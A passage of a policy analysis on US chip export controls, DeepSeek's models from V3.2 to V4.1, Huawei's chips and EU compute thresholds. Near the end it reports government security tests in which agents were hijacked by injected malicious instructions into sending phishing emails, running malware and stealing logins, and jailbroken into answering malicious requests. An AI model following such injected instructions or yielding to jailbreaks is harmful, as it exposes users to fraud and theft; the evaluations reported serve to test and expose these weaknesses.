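The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would license the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, argued that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, much as Jensen Huang had been arguing. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few.

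The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025 but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Nobody can say whether its worldwide caps would have worked.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so this was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. BIS dropped its presumption of denial for such chips and began to review applications case by case. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, outside laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applied when they entered the United States on their way to China.

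Washington's approval led to few deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in mid-July that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence is thought to have covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

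By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes these figures to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. If the figures are right, the chips in Hong Kong had about 24 times the training power of all the Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek in early 2025. A cluster of just 10,000 H200s would be nearly five times as powerful as the one that trained V3.

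Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips in China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Washington had never approved sales of the newer Blackwell generation, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes.

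| Date | American decision | Result for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 | Few sales, as Beijing discourages purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Negligible deliveries until August |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Nvidia halts its Hopper shipments the same week, without explanation |

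The last decision in the table closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use barred chips by renting them in data centres abroad. American officials had worried about this for years. BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover supplying computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill to give it the power to restrict it. In November 2026 BIS acted without the bill, so the rule may face a court challenge. BIS's statement (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries, and doesn't mention DeepSeek.

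The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The unit is the same one the 2022 rule used, speed multiplied by bits. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than that have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, so a foreign intermediary can't do the training for them.

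V3's cluster would have been nearly three times this limit, but the 512 chips that trained R1 would have been under it. A developer that stayed just below 750 chips could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months. The rule will make it hard to train a large new model abroad, but it will be much less of an obstacle to improving an existing one.

### DeepSeek's models from V3.2 to V4.1

DeepSeek did not release a much larger base model in 2025. V3.2, released that December, was still V3 with further training and a form of attention that needs less compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek planned to close the gap by using more compute for pre-training.

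Their test results fit that explanation.

| Test | V3.2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 73.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 82.4 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 25.1 | 26.3 | 37.7 |

V3.2 came within a few points of Google's Gemini in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well, but trailed by much more on questions that depend on broad expert knowledge. DeepSeek had raised its spending on reinforcement learning to more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training, about twice the share for R1.

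DeepSeek could make up some of the difference by letting a model think for longer. An experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, achieved a competitive programming rating of 2,701, close to Gemini's 2,708, but it generated about 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. This approach saves compute in training but uses more of it to answer each question, which is a drawback for a company short of chips.

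The researchers also thought that the gap between open and closed models was widening, partly because open developers spent too little compute after pre-training. They had no reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses, so their view is useful evidence that a lack of compute held them back. It doesn't show that the export controls caused the shortage, since a company may also be unable to afford more compute.

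V4 followed in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training text | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
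| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek thus tripled its pre-training compute in sixteen months, a rate of about 2.2-fold a year. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute across the field had been growing 4.6-fold a year. By that comparison, DeepSeek scaled up at about half the usual rate, as one would expect if the delay argument is right, though American developers may also have slowed since that estimate.

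The extra compute seems to have helped in the way the V3.2 researchers expected. By DeepSeek's account, V4-Pro greatly narrowed the gap in knowledge, though Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed ahead. On reasoning tests, V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. The smaller V4-Flash matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when it reasoned for longer, although its pre-training used a quarter less compute than V3's.

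V4 was also harder to train than V3. The training loss jumped repeatedly, even after engineers went back to an earlier saved version of the model. They found two fixes but admit they don't fully understand them. The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out any training that had to be repeated.

DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, an improvement on the smaller model, in September 2026 and updated it on 17 October. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, the company says the update scored 77.0 on a test of software development, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0. DeepSeek charges at most $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and the newspaper, which the Chinese state controls, describes them as a selection, so the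 results can't show that DeepSeek had caught up in general. But they suggest that it could compete with strong American models on particular tasks almost two years after V3.

### The failed run and the delay

DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2, and V4 sixteen months after V3. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays an account by the Beijing technology outlet 36Kr, whose industry sources described a serious training failure in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. One insider said that people at the company disagreed about the direction of training and that Liang's demands were hard to reconcile with what the engineers could do.

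According to ChinaTalk, the effort to use Chinese chips probably caused the failed run and delayed DeepSeek by months. In its view, DeepSeek had to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, while other Chinese laboratories used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia's abroad. If so, the delay is an indirect effect of the controls, because without them DeepSeek would have had little reason to leave Nvidia. But other laboratories faced the same American rules and avoided the problem, so Beijing's industrial policy and DeepSeek's own choices matter too.

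Money had also become a problem for DeepSeek, although Liang had earlier said that it had never been the problem. According to 36Kr, the company put off training a model that could handle images because it was short of both computing power and cash, and in April 2026 it began looking for outside investors to pay for larger models and keep its staff. Several of its leading researchers had left for Tencent, ByteDance and other companies.

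### The claim about Blackwell chips

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips that smugglers had brought into China after taking apart data centres in other countries. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and called it far-fetched. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips in China. The official didn't explain how the government knew. No public evidence has settled the matter since.

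V4's size doesn't help show whether the export controls failed, because DeepSeek could have trained it on older chips. If DeepSeek's H800s ran as fast as they did in V3's training, pre-training V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million GPU hours, or 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek owns. ChinaTalk concluded that V4 probably relied on Nvidia chips of some kind, but it described DeepSeek as holding back from using smuggled hardware, which fits poorly with the official's claim.

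Software that DeepSeek published in December 2026 is a small clue to whether the export controls failed. According to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, it runs on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's SM100, the technical name for Blackwell's data-centre chips. Someone presumably tested the code on Blackwell chips, but they could have rented them abroad. Developers outside China who want to run DeepSeek's models also have good reason to ask for Blackwell support.

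### Huawei as a replacement

CSIS argued in early 2025 that the controls could work only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia. It thought the controls could slow China in both areas but not stop it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had just told Xi Jinping that his worries about chip supply had eased and that he was leading a network of 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028.

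RAND thought Huawei was falling further behind. Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, was only 1.2 times as fast as the first model in the series, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei had also depended on TSMC, which made at least hundreds of thousands of processors for it in breach of American rules before Washington tightened the checks on chip factories in January 2025.

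By 2026 Huawei's chips were good enough to run DeepSeek's models. Huawei confirmed on 24 April that its Ascend clusters would support V4, and DeepSeek had tested one of V4's main pieces of software on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. The software sends data between the model's experts while the chips calculate, which made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times faster in general use. DeepSeek calculated that, to keep the chips from waiting for data, V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster connections bring little benefit. The 2022 rule relied partly on limiting connection speed to hold Chinese developers back, and designs like this make that limit less effective.

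Training moved to Chinese chips more slowly than inference. The Shenzhen government said that in June 2026 a team led by Huawei used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to train the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 further, adjusting all of its parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Such further training takes a small fraction of the computation needed for pre-training. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, which is far more complex than inference, according to Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

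DeepSeek has since done a great deal of engineering work for Huawei's hardware. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its core software tools, and on 1 December it published the system it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to customers on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at its off-peak price. If that holds in ordinary use, serving models on Huawei's chips is a viable business. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange between Huawei, which has chips but no leading laboratory, and DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs". It predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

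DeepSeek is still planning the harder step, which is to train a model on Chinese chips. It intends to pre-train its next generation, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. The training version of the chip has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that Huawei developed itself. The American restriction of December 2024 was meant to deprive Chinese chipmakers of this kind of memory.

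凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Information, says that DeepSeek is also training a larger model, with 2 trillion parameters, and wants to reach 8 trillion. The site itself roughly estimates that the 2-trillion-parameter model would take 30,000 H200s or Ascend 950s, or 60,000 of the older 910C. That is about as many chips as DeepSeek was thought to own in 2025, so chip supply will matter as much as chip speed. Huawei has to make enough of the new chips for DeepSeek and all its other customers.

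If V5 succeeds on Huawei's chips, the controls will constrain DeepSeek's training much less. Huang would add that they created a competitor. But China was already pursuing chip independence before 2022, and the controls also limit the machines that SMIC can use to make Huawei's processors. The controls gave Huawei more customers but made it harder to supply them, and no one has measured which effect was larger.

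### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months applies only to reasoning tests, and ChinaTalk's writers felt the real gap was larger. Outside measurements suggest a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that, on its index of general capability, the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

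The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. The best American model did better on almost every test, and solved over 20 percent more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Another comparison found that one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and promotes American AI, but DeepSeek also considered its own models weaker at complex tasks.

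These figures cover only released models. Heim and Huang point out that American companies keep some of their best work private while Chinese companies publish theirs, so public tests may understate the gap.

A lag of a few months may seem too short for controls that have supposedly cut off a country's access to chips. But because methods improve so fast, even a large advantage in compute buys little time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a leader whose methods are no better than its follower's needs an advantage of

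k = r^t

to stay t years ahead. The rates below come from the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

| Lead | Advantage needed if compute falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 | 16 |

At tenfold a year, American developers with ten times the compute would be only a year ahead. A seven-month lag is therefore consistent with controls that deprive Chinese developers of most of the chips they want. So controls can work as designed and still gain very little time. Amodei, who expected a decisive moment in 2026 or 2027, might consider a seven-month lead valuable, but it is a short time in which to build the institutions and defences that Heim and Huang had in mind.

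The time lag also doesn't measure the controls' effect on deployment, for which the evidence is patchier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both ran short of chips to serve new users, and one Chinese commentator translated by ChinaTalk says a shortage of inference computing also held back GLM-5.1, another leading Chinese model. American companies run short of chips at busy times too, so these cases would be more informative with figures for how often each country's companies turn customers away.

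### Why the record gives no clear verdict

Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing how far behind Chinese models are with how far behind they would have been without the controls, and only the first can be observed. European developers could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period and didn't reach the frontier either, so China's lag doesn't prove that a chip shortage caused it. With unrestricted access to chips, DeepSeek might have trained a model the size of V4 in 2025, or it might equally have run into the same shortage of money and loss of staff.

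The controls also didn't stay fixed long enough to test. The H20 went from legal to restricted to licensed within four months in 2025. The H200 was barred until January 2026, and after that Beijing did more than Washington to keep it out of China. If a Chinese company ran short of chips in late 2026, that was partly because Beijing had decided to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong. Earlier American restrictions may have led to that decision by convincing Beijing that relying on Nvidia was dangerous, but this is a guess about motives.

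It is unclear what DeepSeek's models show about the export controls, because the company may have used smuggled chips. If it trained V4 on Blackwell chips, V4 shows that enforcement failed, but not how well DeepSeek would have done if enforcement had worked. If it used only H800s bought before October 2023, V4 shows that a company could stay within months of the frontier on three-year-old chips. The two cases call for different responses, because better enforcement would reduce smuggling but wouldn't stop companies from making good use of old chips.

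Distillation has a similar effect. If Chinese laboratories train on the answers of American models, the gap between the models can stay small even if the controls have opened a large gap in hardware. If American companies managed to block distillation, Chinese models might fall further behind even if the laboratories kept all their chips.

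## Whether compute thresholds still identify the models that need oversight

Compute thresholds, unlike export controls, should be judged by whether the models that need oversight lie above them and most others lie below. DeepSeek's models are a difficult case for the European threshold because all of them up to V4 appear to lie below it, though the largest is so close that the uncertainty in its compute estimate could put it above.

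V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and V4-Pro's about 9.7 × 10^24.

| Threshold | Use in law | V3's pre-training | V4-Pro's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guide to which models are general-purpose | 33 times the threshold | 97 times the threshold |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 33 percent of it | 97 percent of it |
| 10^26 | President Biden's order until January 2025, then state laws in California and New York | 3 percent of it | 10 percent of it |

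### What counts towards the European threshold

V4-Pro would reach the European threshold with another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 percent of its pre-training compute. The estimate excludes all work DeepSeek did on the model after pre-training, much of which counts under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally require developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. Developers must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

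For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. The same proportion would bring V4-Pro's total training compute to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold.

But one of the exceptions in the guidelines may fit V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The guidelines let developers leave out the compute used to train the parent models in distillation, even if those models are their own. On a literal reading, DeepSeek could leave out the specialists and count only the final stage. Outsiders would need compute figures for both stages to tell which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on. The guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, which for 9.7 × 10^24 allows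 anything from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

Only some of DeepSeek's engineering lowers the amount of compute counted under the law. V3's mixture of experts reduced that total, but its faster 8-bit arithmetic saved money without reducing it, because the guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

No authority appears to have publicly classified V3 or V4-Pro as a systemic-risk model under the EU's AI Act. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis of the company's implications for Europe, left open whether the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to R1 and predicted that this would be one of the EU AI Office's first important decisions. V3 and R1 came out before those duties took effect in August 2025, and V4-Pro came out afterwards. The Commission could impose fines from August 2026. The duties can apply to a Chinese company that gives its model away, because the Act covers free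 downloads in the EU.

### How long a capability stays above a fixed threshold

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a capability first reached with C₀ FLOP stays above a threshold T for

t = log(C₀ / T) / log r

years. A capability first reached at exactly 10^25 FLOP drops below the European threshold with the next improvement. The table shows what would happen if the threshold were ten times lower, at 10^24. It uses two of the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, and Scher's median for catching up.

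| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time above 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |

Cutting the threshold tenfold would therefore extend its usefulness by one or two years. DeepSeek's record is consistent with this estimate. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and 21 months later DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, with a third of 10^25 FLOP.

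A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon cover very small models. To keep GPT-4's level of capability in scope until December 2026, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute needed to reach that level fell threefold each year, or to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP if it fell sixfold. The Commission's guidelines give the first figure for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone.

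Developers are training more models above the existing thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. It warns that this could overwhelm regulators and burden developers whose models are no longer exceptional. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise, but would exempt even more cheaply trained models with capabilities that were recently at the frontier.

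### Abilities that add little to the count

R1 also shows that further training can greatly improve a model's performance on some tasks while adding little compute, which would be a problem for thresholds even if pre-training never became more efficient. R1 scored twice as high as V3 in competition mathematics after about 5 percent more GPU hours of training. If those hours involved as much calculation as the hours spent training V3, they raised the total from 33 to 35 percent of the European threshold.

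The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem by treating everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek therefore couldn't restart the compute count by training V3 further and giving it a new name.

The rule is looser for other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 used less than a sixth of V3's training compute, so another company could have downloaded V3, taught it to reason in the same way, and stayed well below the limit. Fine-tuning typically takes even less, under 1 percent of the compute for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance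 of AI Compute* (2026).

Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it calculate for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. However, performance can plateau, and developers may need a lot of research to improve it further. For example, according to the paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

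Adding inference to the legal count wouldn't help much. V3.2-Speciale, the version of V3.2 that reasons at great length, wrote about 77,000 tokens per competitive programming problem. At two operations per active parameter per token, that comes to

2 × 37 billion × 77,000 ≈ 5.7 × 10^15 FLOP

or about two billionths of V3's pre-training compute. The calculation may make a big difference to the answer, but it makes almost none to the total. Counting the inference of all users together would produce a large number, but it would mostly measure how popular the model is. As the paper points out, a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. One repair it considers is a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26.

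Distillation creates a similar gap. If the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller reasoning models had 3,000 tokens each, generating them took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/18,000 of the compute used to pre-train V3. A developer would have to count that compute if the examples were private, but could leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, even though the student model benefits from it.

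### Whether thresholds need to measure danger

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, criticised compute thresholds in July 2024, six months before R1. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds written into law as fixed numbers are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere develops language models and so had an interest in how governments regulate them, but R1 illustrates her point because it gained much of its ability from a kind of training that adds little to total training compute.

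Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. They call thresholds imperfect and insufficient on their own. They want regulators to use capability tests as well, and consider it misguided to argue over which of the two is better.

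The filter argument works much better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model can show at the next stage, at some expense, that it is harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach that stage. The defence therefore depends on how often the filter misses dangerous models and whether regulators have another way to find them.

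So far, DeepSeek's record supports the narrower claim that large developers reach new capabilities first. A regulator that watched only the largest developers would have seen each level of capability months before DeepSeek reached it. But DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so the regulator would have had only those months to prepare before that level of capability became publicly available.

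Heim and Koessler also recommend more research on effective compute, a measure that adjusts for better methods. If a model's methods are m times as efficient as those of a reference model, then

effective compute = actual compute × m

V3's effective compute, measured against the less efficient Llama 3.1 405B, was at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. Using effective compute would deal with the efficiency problem if regulators could agree on the efficiency multiplier, m. But estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 2-fold to 60-fold, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation could choose a favourable reference model. Regulators would also need to test the finished model to find out how efficient its methods were, so they would lose the advantage of knowing the number in advance.

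Much of the dispute is about whether oversight should apply to the most advanced models of the time or to any model above a fixed level of danger. The AI Act takes the first approach. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines expect that level to rise over time. Under this definition, a model as good as GPT-4 no longer needs the strictest oversight, so it isn't a failure if such a model falls below the compute threshold. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears. For that kind of risk, greater efficiency is a serious problem because it lets more developers build such a model.

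V3 and R1 may have met the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities when they came out, since they were close to the best models of their kind. The Commission can designate such models even below the compute threshold, but it has to notice them, examine them and justify the designation. Above the threshold, it is up to the developer to show why its model should be exempt.

### Whether the models below the threshold were dangerous

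Shortly after R1's release, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's models would produce information about biological weapons that people couldn't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information. He didn't think the models of the time were dangerous in this way, but thought models might become so later in 2025 or in 2026.

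Amodei gave no scores, questions or description of the method, and he didn't identify the version of the model. His company, Anthropic, also competes with DeepSeek. His account is better evidence that the model had weak safeguards than that it could help someone make a weapon, because that depends on whether its answers were correct and complete.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The comparison also covered security.

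CAISI tried to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

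Other tests also found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, and the company LatticeFlow assessed DeepSeek models against the requirements of the AI Act and ranked them last for cybersecurity among the models they tested. The models were also easier to hijack than the base versions they were built from, so further training had apparently made them less secure. DeepSeek has acknowledged part of the problem. Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models* reports that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in the company's own safety tests, but that users could jailbreak them if no outside safeguards were in place.

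Lutnick used the CAISI results to declare that American AI "dominates". The difference between 94 and 8 percent is too large to be explained by his department's interest in promoting American AI, but it measures only whether a model responds. A model may respond to a dangerous request with a wrong answer, or with one the user could have found on the web. Hijacking is a real risk to users whatever the model's size, but it is a security fault in a product and has little to do with how much compute went into training.

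V4-Pro is a harder case because it's much more capable. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and ran the model on its own rented servers. CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the chance of success is

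p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. It did worse on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software test that developers couldn't have trained on. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated its success rate at 32 percent from a subset of the tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

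The comparison with GPT-5 makes it harder to regard models below the threshold as harmless. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. If V4-Pro is about as capable, an open model near or below 10^25 FLOP had reached a level that an American developer thought needed extra safeguards. But this argument is indirect, because CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro didn't test the model's safeguards or its ability to help with weapons, and two models with similar general scores can differ in their knowledge of biology.

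CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, looked at safeguards in a newer Chinese model and used V4-Pro for comparison. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, presumably including V4-Pro, but much more often than American ones. The test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. CAISI tested the American models with all the safeguards their developers provide to the public, but tested the Chinese ones without adding any, as someone who downloaded them would probably run them.

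GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. Refusals offer little protection in an open model, because anyone who has the parameters can change them so that the model stops refusing. CAISI's results show how easily someone could misuse a model through prompts alone, so CAISI treats them as a minimum.

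There is good evidence that R1's safeguards are weak, but no public evidence that it could provide serious help with a weapon. Whether V4-Pro has dangerous capabilities remains unclear. A compute threshold couldn't have detected the weak safeguards, because they depend on what a developer chooses to do after training. It can at most indicate which models are capable enough for missing safeguards to matter, and V4-Pro is close to that point by both measures.

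### How the laws changed after R1

The largest change came when President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out. The revocation fulfilled a promise in the Republican Party's July 2024 platform and had nothing to do with DeepSeek. The order's threshold would not have covered V3 or R1 anyway.

In Europe, officials did link a possible change to the threshold to DeepSeek. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an early 2025 article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier. He said that many models were probably already above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could also reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and that capability tests should supplement it.

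The first of these developments suggests raising the threshold, which would also have suited the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while the second suggests lowering it. Pinsent Masons thought the Commission would probably consider designating a widely used app like DeepSeek's whether or not its model reached the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left the presumption at 10^25 FLOP but raised the approximate level above which a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that this level rose from about 10^22 FLOP in an earlier draft to 10^23 in the final version. The Commission explained that the smaller models behind the draft figure came from universities and other non-commercial researchers and didn't represent the models the Act should cover. This reason is unrelated to DeepSeek, and both figures are far below V3's training compute.

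The guidelines' detailed rules for counting the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data suit models like R1 better than counting pre-training alone would. But the AI Act, which became law before R1 existed, already mentioned both. The European Commission has since taken the preliminary view that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers a designation, and it relates this view to the rise of AI agents.

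American states kept the 10^26 threshold and combined it with other tests. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Others later made a similar argument based on DeepSeek, but Newsom raised his objection three months before V3 was released.

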